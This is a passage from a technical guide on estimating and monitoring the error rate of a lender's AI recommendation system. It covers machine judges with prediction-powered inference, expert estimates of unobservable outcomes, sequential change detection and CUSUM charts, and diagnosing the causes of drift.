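The first sum runs over all N decisions and the second over the n reviewed ones. The value of fᵢ is 1 if the judge flags decision i and 0 otherwise, and zᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds the decision wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose reviewers find errors in 25 of their 500 files (5.0%) and the judge flags 36 of the same files (7.2%). The judge has overstated the error rate by 2.2 percentage points, so the lender subtracts 2.2 points from the judge's 6.2% flag rate for all decisions and reports 4.0%.

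The correction works for any judge, however inaccurate, as long as the 500 files are a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long known the formula as the difference estimator.

The lender also has to finalize the judge before looking at this month's reviews. If it keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until the flags match the reviewers' verdicts, the gap between flags and verdicts will be smaller on the 500 reviewed files than on the other 9,500. It should use earlier months' reviews to revise the instructions. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's flags. If the reviewers and the judge all misread the same payslip format, the correction won't account for those errors.

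### Why a good judge can add nothing

The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(Var(z − f)/n + Var(f)/N).

For the lender this is about 0.89 points, the same as for the 500 reviews alone, so adding the judge's assessments of 10,000 decisions has not made the estimate more precise.

Adding the judge makes the lender's estimate only slightly less noisy, even though the judge agrees with the reviewers on 96.3% of decisions. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 95.9%. When the lender uses reviews alone, the noise comes from how many errors happen to land in the sample, about 20 on average. When it adds the judge, the noise comes from how many disagreements land in the sample, about 18 on average, of which four are errors the judge missed and 14 are false flags.

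The formula's second term cancels the small remaining gain. The term is included because the formula treats the month's decisions as a sample of what the system would decide in general. If the lender only wants the error rate for that month's decisions, the term disappears. With the finite-population correction, the standard error is then 0.83 points instead of 0.86, which is still hardly enough to justify the extra work.

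Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix the problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ + λ × (judge's rate on all decisions − judge's rate on reviewed decisions).

At λ = 0 the lender ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it gets the earlier formula. The formula uses the judge's flags to check whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or few bad decisions. In the example, the judge flagged 7.2% of the reviewed files but only 6.2% of all decisions, so the sample probably contained too many bad ones. The lender should therefore lower its estimate from 5.0%, by an amount that depends on λ.

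The weight with the smallest standard error is

λ = Cov(z, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

which for the lender is about 0.5. Only 328 of the judge's 616 flags are right, so an extra flag is worth about half an error. With this weight the estimate is 5.0% + 0.5 × (6.2% − 7.2%), or 4.5%, and the standard error falls to 0.70 points. The margin of error is 1.4 points instead of 1.7. The lender would need about 810 reviews to get the same precision without the judge, so at half an hour per file the judge saves about 155 hours a month.

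The next table uses the same judge, 500 reviews and 10,000 decisions, and changes only the true error rate. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| True error rate | Reviews alone | Judge at full weight | Best weight | Judge at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 4.1% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 1.60 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

At an error rate of 1%, four out of five flags are false, and using the judge at full weight nearly doubles the standard error. Even the best weight barely helps. A judge needs a very low rate of false flags to be useful for a very accurate system.

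*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between the judge and the human. That correlation is 0.64 here, and its square, 0.40, is roughly the share of variance the judge can remove when the lender has far more decisions than reviews.

The lender doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from reviews that contain only about 20 errors. A poor guess adds little to the standard error, which is still 0.73 points at a weight of 0.3 or 0.7. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), the combined estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the judge is biased. The safest choice is therefore a weight calculated from earlier months. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead estimate the weight from the current data and say the result is essentially never worse than using reviews alone, but their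 proofs are for large samples, and 20 errors may be too few for them to apply.

### Unequal inclusion probabilities

If some decisions are more likely to enter the review sample than others, the lender has to weight the gaps. Egami and colleagues proposed a general method for this in 2023, called design-based supervised learning. For an error rate, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) × [Σ fᵢ + Σ (zᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ],

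where πᵢ is the inclusion probability and the second sum again covers only reviewed cases. "Design-based" means that the result depends on the lender knowing how it drew the sample, and not on any theory of how the judge makes mistakes.

In the Neyman sample described earlier, each reviewed clear approval stands for 32.9 decisions and each borderline case for 9.1. If the judge flags a clear approval and the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the lender subtracts 32.9 errors from the judge's total. If the judge misses an error in a borderline case, the lender adds 9.1. The Neyman sample alone had a standard error of 0.73 points. Adding a judge that is equally accurate in all three groups, with a suitable weight for each group, would reduce it to about 0.57.

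### The race-blind charging study

California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports that hide people's race, names and skin colour. At least half of the state's prosecutors' offices hide these details with bc2, a tool built on a language model, and they used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), whose authors include the tool's developers, uses design-based supervised learning to estimate how often bc2 fails to hide one of these details.

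The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and had a newer and more expensive language model check them for missed details. Because this model might miss the same details as the model inside bc2, a person also checked 103 of the reports, 78 short and 25 long. Each of the 2,081 short reports had about a 1 in 26 chance of selection, and each of the 2,798 long ones had about a 1 in 140 chance.

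After correction, 3.3% of the reports still contained at least one detail that the law requires to be removed. The figure was 6.7% when the count included locations, which bc2 also removes although the law doesn't require it. An earlier version of the tool had failed on 30.0% of the reports by this broader measure. The validation revealed many of the faults that the team then fixed. Walia and colleagues warn that the final figure may be somewhat too low because they improved and tested the tool on the same reports.

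The 3.3% figure is less precise than it looks. It describes 1,067 long reports, and the main results table gives no confidence interval. A person read only 25 long reports, and if those were spread evenly, only about ten belonged to the 1,067. If the judge had overlooked details in 5% of long reports, a random sample of 25 would include none of those reports more than a quarter of the time, and the correction would then miss the problem. The judge seemed more likely to flag too much than too little, since it sometimes flagged a person's height or the name of a motorway. Still, the human sample is better evidence that the judge isn't wildly wrong than that the rate is 3.3% rather than, say, 6%.

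The headline figure was about long reports, but the team sampled few of them, presumably because they take longer to read. A lender in the same position should devote more of its reviews to the group whose rate it intends to publish.

Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of processed reports, about a fifth of the validated rate. The two figures cover different documents, and prosecutors can report only the missed names they notice.

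### Choosing reviews where the judge is unreliable

The judge can help choose which decisions people review, as well as help interpret the reviews. Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, gives decisions a higher chance of review when the judge is more likely to be wrong about them, then uses the weighted formula above to correct the estimate.

The lender first turns the judge's flags into a probability p that each decision is wrong. In earlier months, 53% of flagged decisions and 0.9% of unflagged ones were wrong. The typical gap between p and the reviewer's verdict is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.50 for flagged decisions and 0.09 for unflagged ones. Reviews are most useful where this gap is large, so the lender sets each decision's inclusion probability in proportion to it. It reviews about 130 of the 616 flagged decisions and 370 of the 9,384 unflagged ones.

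The standard error falls to about 0.53 points, compared with 0.70 when the lender draws the reviews at random and uses the judge only afterwards. A simple random sample without the judge would need about 1,400 reviews to reach 0.53. The lender should also find about 69 errors it can correct among the 130 flagged decisions it reviews.

With only two kinds of decision, flagged and unflagged, this is the same as Neyman allocation. A judge that gives a separate probability for each decision allows finer choices, but it may be confident when it is wrong. As with any risk score, errors in decisions the judge is confident about would then get large weights and make the estimate unstable. The lender should therefore still draw some reviews at random from the full list.

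Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, ask how to divide human checks between segments when an organisation wants a separate estimate for each. They measure a segment's difficulty, A, by the variance in human answers that remains after the best use of the machine's prediction. If w is the segment's importance and c the cost of a check, the ideal number of checks is proportional to

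√(wA/c).

If the lender cares equally about the error rates in all three groups, and the judge is equally accurate in each, the formula allocates 105 reviews to clear approvals, 257 to borderline cases and 138 to clear rejections.

Nobody knows A in advance, so the method estimates it from the checks as they come in. It sends each new check to the segment where it could plausibly do the most good per dollar, given the uncertainty about each one. Segments with few checks so far therefore get more of them, which guards against judging a segment easy because its first few checks happened to go well.

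The savings on real data were small. In a simulation, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it needed up to 4.5% fewer, even though the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest. For the lender, 4.5% would be about 22 files a month. Ye and colleagues found larger gains in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty varied together. Their real data were survey answers, though, and learning a segment's difficulty is probably slower when the goal is to find rare errors.

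### Letting experts stand in for missing outcomes

The lender cannot learn from the judge or the reviewers which of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. But experts might have an informed opinion, and organisations in some fields have used such opinions in place of the missing outcomes.

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a way to combine expert decisions with outcomes. An organisation trains a model to predict its experts' decisions, then finds the cases where the model is almost certain the experts would make the decision that hides the outcome. For those cases, it treats the experts' implied prediction as if it were the outcome, and it learns from real outcomes everywhere else. For example, if experienced loan officers turned down almost everyone with three current defaults, the lender would label those applicants as defaulters. This provides data where weighting fails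 because too few applicants were approved.

The researchers tested the idea on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children and, for investigated reports, showed whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, adding the workers' confident decisions did not change overall performance, probably because workers rarely dismissed a call with near-certainty. The method clearly helped only when the researchers altered the data so that the confident dismissals were correct.

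De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address a weakness in this approach in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. If one person handles all the night calls, a model may predict those decisions very confidently, but that shows only that this person is consistent. Their method therefore checks how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and keeps only cases where no single expert has much influence. They report that it better identified high-risk children whose danger wasn't captured in placement records.

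Both versions assume that experts are right when they agree. But experts can also agree because they share a prejudice or were trained on the same mistaken rule, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that observed data alone can't distinguish such agreement from correct agreement.

The lender has two further problems. First, its officers now follow every recommendation, so their recent decisions are perfectly consistent but only repeat the AI's output. The lender would have to use decisions from before it adopted the AI. Second, a rejection doesn't mean that an officer expected a default. With a break-even point of 7.5%, an officer should reject an applicant with a 20% risk of default, even though that applicant will probably repay. Labelling that applicant a defaulter would usually be wrong.

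### Asking for probabilities instead

Asking experts for a probability makes more sense. The best example comes from intensive care, where doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patients then die, so nobody learns whether they would have recovered.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international specialists to review 1,431 such deaths at one hospital, including some from organ failure or a second arrest. Three or four specialists usually reviewed each case, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 36% of cases all the specialists put the chance below 1%, and in 16% all put it at 1% or more. In the other 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. The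 reviews took 1,032 hours of the specialists' time.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to evaluate models that predict recovery. It scored each model separately on 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 whose outcomes were unknowable. For known outcomes, the measures were the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for recovery, 0 for none). For the rest, the measure was the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate. The table shows three versions of one model, which differ mainly in how much weight the experts' estimates had in training.

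| Weight on experts | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models have similar AUCs but make different predictions. The first gives many of the patients whose outcomes are unknown a good chance of recovery where the experts saw almost none. The last agrees with the experts largely because it predicts a poor outcome for nearly everybody. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.22 it would get by giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance of recovery, the share who recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), an earlier study with the same panel, also found that models with similar results on known outcomes could differ materially on patients whose outcomes were unknown.

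The gap from the experts measures agreement, not accuracy, so Shen and colleagues don't combine the two scores. If the experts are too pessimistic, the first model may be less than 41 points from the truth.

### Testing the experts

An organisation can check its experts on cases whose outcomes it knows. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The experts did well. Their median answer was the highest category, a better than even chance of recovery, and no answer was below the 25% to 50% category. But because all 30 patients had recovered, an expert who always gave the top answer would also have passed. The test doesn't show whether patients with an estimated 1% chance of recovery actually had a 1% chance, and the researchers say they can't assess this for most cases.

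A fairer test would include both good and bad results. The lender could take 600 loans that have matured, restore each file to its contents on the day of application, and ask reviewers for the probability of default, which is a different question from the one in a normal blind review. Suppose their estimates average 6%, which implies 36 defaults, and 30 borrowers defaulted. That difference could easily be chance, so the reviewers pass the test.

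Suppose the same reviewers now estimate that rejected applicants have a 30% risk, when the true figure is 20%. The lender couldn't have predicted this error from the test, because the borrowers in it had predicted risks of 2% to 7%, and skill at telling 3% from 6% doesn't guarantee skill at telling 20% from 30%. Reviewers have also spent years seeing which borrowers repay, but they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Intensive-care specialists face a worse problem, because when treatment is withdrawn after a poor prognosis, the patient's death seems to confirm the prognosis.

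To test the reviewers on rejected applicants, the lender needs outcomes for some of them, and the only dependable way to get these is to lend to some at random. Suppose it lends to 480 randomly chosen rejected applicants. The reviewers would expect 144 defaults, but the lender would see about 96, a gap of almost five standard deviations if defaults are independent. The reviewers would therefore have overestimated the risk by about ten percentage points. The lender can correct for this as it did for the machine judge, by subtracting those ten points from the reviewers' average estimate over a large set of rejected files.

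This removes the bias but adds very little precision. With the earlier example's rejected applicants at 9%, 18% and 35% risk, even a reviewer who knew everyone's exact risk would only reduce the margin of error from 3.6 points to 3.5. The gain is small because whether a particular person defaults is largely luck, whereas whether a recommendation broke the policy is mostly a matter of fact that a good judge can get right. With the random loans, the lender hardly needs the experts' estimates for the overall rate. It needs the estimates most when it can't make random loans, but without those loans it can't check whether the estimates are right.

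### Reporting the results side by side

The lender should report these measures separately rather than merge them into a single accuracy score. If it averaged the share of correct decisions with a measure of forecasting accuracy, the score could stay the same while decision errors doubled and forecasts improved.

| Question | Evidence | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did recommendations follow the policy? | 500 blind reviews plus the machine judge | All 10,000 this month | 4.5% wrong, ± 1.4 points |
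| Did borrowers default as often as predicted? | Repayment records after 12 months | 6,000 loans issued a year ago | 5.0% predicted, 5.0% observed |
| What risk do reviewers see in rejected applicants? | Reviewers' estimates | A sample of rejected files | 30% on average (opinion) |
| How often do rejected applicants default? | 480 random approvals | Rejections from the test year | 20%, ± 3.6 points |

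Each line should name the model version, since the reviews cover this month's decisions and the repayments cover decisions at least a year old. The third line needs its label. A confidence interval around the 30% would show only how much the average might change with different files, and readers could mistake it for uncertainty about actual defaults. Elmer and colleagues suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts may give a more credible range than the average does. If the fourth line is available, the lender should base its decisions on that and use the third only to judge how far its reviewers can be trusted.

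Walia and colleagues similarly separated the question of whether bc2 followed the law from whether following the law hides a person's race. bc2 removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of the reports. To test whether race could still be inferred, they used a language model's ratings of the clues in each report to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. Within a county, the AUC was 0.82 for the original reports and still 0.70 with only the legally required details removed, compared with 0.53 from basic facts such as the alleged offence. Removing locations and other physical descriptions as well lowered the AUC to 0.63. Better compliance couldn't have lowered the 0.70, because the law doesn't require removing the clues that remained.

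## Deciding whether performance has changed

The lender's estimated error rate varies by chance from month to month, so the lender needs a rule for deciding when a rise is more than chance. The rule has to stay reliable if staff apply it every month for years.

### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the lender runs it once. If it runs 12 independent monthly tests and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

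1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a common method that compares recent results with a baseline and repeats the test after every new observation. The method raised false alarms in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another, even though nothing in the data had changed.

The lender could use a Bonferroni correction, running each of the 12 tests at about the 0.4% level to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. If each test uses all the data so far, however, successive tests overlap heavily. The correction ignores this overlap, which makes real changes harder to detect than necessary, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

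### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed control charts for factories in the 1920s. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from its normal level. For the lender, one standard deviation is 0.89 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 6.8%, or 34 errors in 500 reviews.

If the true rate stays at 4.1%, about one month in 300 will reach that limit. But if the rate rises to 6%, each month has only a 25% chance of reaching it, so the lender will wait four months on average for an alarm. The chart compares each month with the limit separately, so three months in a row at 6.2% would not trigger an alarm.

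### A likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood-ratio test accumulates the evidence from every review. It compares two possibilities, here that the error rate is still 4.1% and that it is now 6%. The lender starts with a score of 1. After each review it multiplies the score by

- 0.06 / 0.041, or about 1.46, if the recommendation was wrong;
- 0.94 / 0.959, or about 0.98, if it was right.

The test signals a change when the score reaches 20. Suppose reviewers find 30 errors in the first 500 files. The score is then (0.06/0.041)³⁰ × (0.94/0.959)⁴⁷⁰, or about 7.5. If errors continue at the same rate, the score will pass 20 about halfway through the second month. With 20 errors instead of 30, the score would have fallen to 0.14.

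If the true rate is 4.1%, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average multiplier is 0.041 × (0.06/0.041) + 0.959 × (0.94/0.959) = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, means the lender has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false signal, even if it checks the score after every review.

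If the true rate is 6%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.06 × ln(0.06/0.041) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.959) = 0.00404

per review. Reaching 20 therefore takes about ln(20) / 0.00404, or 740 reviews, which is a month and a half at 500 a month. The true average is slightly higher because the last error usually carries the score past 20. Luck matters too, and in roughly one case in ten the test would need more than three months. A larger rise is easier to detect. If the rate jumped to 8%, the same test would need only about 250 reviews.

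This calculation treats the 4.1% baseline as known. If the true rate had been 5% all along, the test would have about a 65% chance of signalling within a year, even though nothing had changed. It also assumes that the sample is a simple random one and that the rise was present from the start. After six months with no change in the rate, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.00002. If the rate then rose to 6%, the score would take more than five months just to return to 1. The test is therefore best suited to checking a new model version from its first day.

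### CUSUM charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by never letting the score fall below its starting point. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the rule for yes-or-no results:

new S = max(0, old S + W).

W is the logarithm of the multiplier in the likelihood-ratio test. The lender's W is 0.381 for a wrong recommendation and −0.020 for a correct one, so about 19 correct recommendations cancel one error. The chart signals when S reaches a threshold the lender chose.

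A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Its designers therefore look at the average run length, which is the average number of reviews before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. These are approximate figures for the lender:

| Threshold | Average reviews before a false alarm | Average reviews to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
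| 3.0 | 5,200 (10 months) | 540 |
| 4.6 | 30,000 (5 years) | 930 |
| 6.0 | 126,000 (21 years) | 1,270 |

The middle row seems a reasonable choice for a lender. It detects the rise in about two months, half the time a three-sigma chart takes.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured the same trade-off on risk models for 16 diseases, after introducing an artificial change. Raising the CUSUM threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The chart detected 38 of 48 changes instead of 41, and the average detection delay rose from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9.

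### Confidence sequences and a tolerated rise

A lender may not care whether the error rate has risen from 4.1% to 4.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that signals only when the error rate exceeds its old level by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals with, for example, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however many checks are made. With ordinary 95% intervals, the 95% chance applies to each check separately.

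The lender would first calculate an upper confidence limit for the old error rate. After each new review, it would update a lower limit for the current rate and raise an alarm if that limit exceeded the old rate's upper limit by more than the tolerance. This method accounts for uncertainty in the old error rate, which the likelihood-ratio test did not, and needs no assumption about how the data might change.

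This makes the test less sensitive. If 1,000 baseline reviews contain 41 errors, the upper limit for the baseline error rate is about 5.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the current rate's lower limit would have to exceed 6.5%, so a rise to 6% would almost never trigger an alarm. With 10,000 baseline reviews, the upper limit would be about 4.5%, and the test could eventually detect the rise.

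When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate stayed at 4.1% for a year and then rose to 6%, this average would take about 13 more months to exceed 5.1%. To detect such a rise sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests signals. With a new test each month at the 1% level, the average time to a false alarm would be at least 100 months.

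One test of the method used a network trained to read handwritten digits and tolerated a 10% rise in errors. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise errors beyond that limit. Moving the digits did, even though people would probably find that distortion the easiest to cope with. A monitor that checked only for unusual images could have raised alarms about all three.

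Dolin and colleagues also want health AI to have a predefined limit on how far performance can drop, or a fixed minimum standard. They propose testing first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of accuracy. To reduce the number of labels needed, they suggest checking results as they arrive and choosing which cases experts label, for example those where the model's predictions are most uncertain. They argue for a research programme and leave the choice of test and the shortage of labels as open problems. Testing in this order is risky for a lender because a faulty software update can make the system worse without changing the data. The lender should therefore test the error rate directly.

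### Detection times and false alarms

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to use a machine judge. Each step had one case with a correct label and 15 with only the judge's label. In an image test, the average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original, which used only correct labels, at about step 800. In a test of a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the original at about step 530.

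The judge shortened the delay by 20% in one test and 12% in the other. False alarms stayed below the target rate, but the usual settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, more than most lenders would accept. The researchers also created the deterioration themselves, using benchmark data.

Methods with a guarantee for indefinite monitoring can be slower to detect a change than methods without one. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tested a monitor of forecast calibration that has such a guarantee on 10,000 simulated data streams. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of them and detected a sudden change after 77 observations on average. ADWIN, an older method that adjusts how much past data it uses, needed 27 observations on average and raised false alarms in 0.9% of the streams. However, ADWIN lacks the guarantee, and each stream had only 2,500 observations before the change,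 so it might raise false alarms in more streams over longer monitoring. Four other common detectors, all on default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams.

Results on real data are less reassuring. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested sequential detectors on recorded forecasts from a deployed system, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Their guarantees did not apply because the data violated the tests' assumptions. The lender's reviews could also violate those assumptions if a faulty template produces a burst of errors every few months. Before relying on a test, the lender should run it on past periods it believes were stable and count the alarms.

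### Waiting for defaults

A 12-month default measure can't confirm a change in less than a year, whichever test is used. If an update makes the system break the credit policy from 1 January, reviews could give a signal by mid-February, but January's loans won't all have reached 12 months until the end of the following January. The first warning of a change in borrowers' risk has to come from early indicators such as missed first payments.

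When the lender tests whether the default rate has changed, it should count each loan only when it reaches 12 months. Counting defaults earlier, before the good loans made at the same time can be counted, would inflate the default rate and set off any test.

Correlated defaults are a bigger problem, as they are for a single calibration test. If a sequential test assumes defaults are independent, an ordinary bad year could cause it to falsely signal that the model is broken.

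### Finding out what changed

Suppose the CUSUM chart signals a change and the estimated error rate is now 6%. The system may have become worse, but the lender might also have different applicants, a new credit policy or stricter reviewers. The lender can separate these explanations by holding some of these factors fixed.

| Check | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reweight this month's reviews to the old mix of applicants | The applicant mix, if the rise disappears |
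| Judge this month's recommendations by the old policy | The standard, if the rise disappears |
| Have today's reviewers judge old recommendations by the old policy | The reviewers, if they find more errors than before |
| Run old applications through the current system | The system, if it now makes more errors by the old policy |

Suppose 8,000 applicants in the example month were salaried, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 2,000 were self-employed, with an error rate of 10.5%. This gives the usual 410 errors. After an advertising campaign, 4,375 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed. If the rate in each group stays the same, the overall rate rises to 6.0%. Weighting the salaried rate at 80% and the self-employed rate at 20%, the groups' shares before the campaign, brings the overall rate back to 4.1%.

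The lender should define the mix by facts about the applicants, not by the model's scores. If a new version were less certain about every applicant, more applications would count as borderline, and reweighting to the old share of borderline cases would hide the deterioration. The increase in errors also matters even if a changed mix caused it, because 600 people a month now get a wrong recommendation instead of 410.

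An ordinary CUSUM can signal for the same reason. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* credits Steiner and colleagues with a version for surgery that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk. The lender could likewise compare each review's result with the error rate it expects for that kind of applicant.

To check whether reviewers' standards have changed, the lender can mix 500 old files into their normal work without marking them as old. Suppose the original reviewers found 21 errors in these files and today's team finds 31. Both teams marked the same 18 files as wrong, the original team marked three others, and today's team marked 13 others. If standards hadn't changed, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 13 would happen only about 2% of the time. If the 21 and 31 errors had come from two different samples of 500, a difference at least that large would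 happen about 15% of the time with unchanged standards. Using the same files removes the chance variation in which cases each team gets.

A machine judge needs the same check. *Who Drifted* has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of cases, so any change in those scores must come from the judge. Its tests also show that when an organisation increases its other monitoring, it has to increase these repeat checks too. Otherwise it may first notice the judge's change in the scores for new cases and blame the system.

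Automatic diagnosis is possible in simple settings. A monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) tracks the mix of cases separately from the relation between cases and outcomes. It made no mistakes in ten runs on each of four kinds of artificial data. In practice, several changes often happen at once, for example when a lender revises its policy and its software in the same week. Introducing them a month apart would make the cause much easier to identify.

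### Testing many groups

A lender that monitors 20 groups of applicants with separate tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. With the likelihood-ratio test, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 400. This doubles the threshold's logarithm, and so doubles the number of reviews needed to detect a rise from 4.1% to 6% in one group, from about 740 to 1,480. A group with 25 reviews a month would take almost five years to reach that number.

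Dolin and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One such method, e-BH, makes it easier to detect when several groups get worse at once. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, a single group still needs a score of 400, but if four groups each reach 100, the lender can act on all four.

Small groups also make input monitoring less reliable. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved and is often applied by lenders to credit scores. The index often raised false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 cases. The lender can reserve strict tests for a few groups where errors would do the most harm, sample those groups more heavily, and treat unusual results in other groups as a reason to collect more reviews.

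### Fixing the response in advance

The lender should write down its tests, thresholds and responses before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who likes the system can raise the threshold as the score approaches it, while a critic can search through the groups until one looks bad. For a newly installed version, the lender could use the likelihood-ratio score like this:

| Score | Response | Chance of ever reaching it if nothing has changed | Average reviews needed at a 6% error rate |
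|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Double the number of reviews | At most 20% | 400 |
| 20 | Investigate the cause and have people decide the affected cases | At most 5% | 740 |
| 100 | Withdraw the new version | At most 1% | 1,140 |

The lender can double the reviews because the score looks bad without invalidating the test, since the guarantee holds even if the lender decides along the way whether to collect more data. The right thresholds depend on the harm caused by delays and false alarms. At a 6% error rate, each month of delay means another 190 wrong recommendations, while a false alarm may mean weeks of unnecessary manual work. Some events should prompt action regardless of the score, such as the discovery that the system has been using an applicant's race.

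*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes an automatic version for clinical software, in which poor outcomes or gaps between groups of patients reduce what the system may do without human approval. The model stays the same, and a log records each restriction. Automatic responses can also do harm. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the action that each alarm triggered caused the damage, and the paper concludes that organisations need a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong. Sending cases to people is usually easier to reverse than retraining the model.

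Withdrawing the AI system is only safe if the lender has something better to use instead. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that switching off a machine judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, and recommends verifying the fallback before release. A lender whose officers haven't assessed an application unaided for two years should test them on a sample of files before relying on them as its fallback.

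After an alarm, the lender should draw a new sample to estimate how bad the problem is. The reviews that triggered the alarm tend to make the problem look worse than it is, because the score is most likely to cross a threshold just after an unlucky run of errors.
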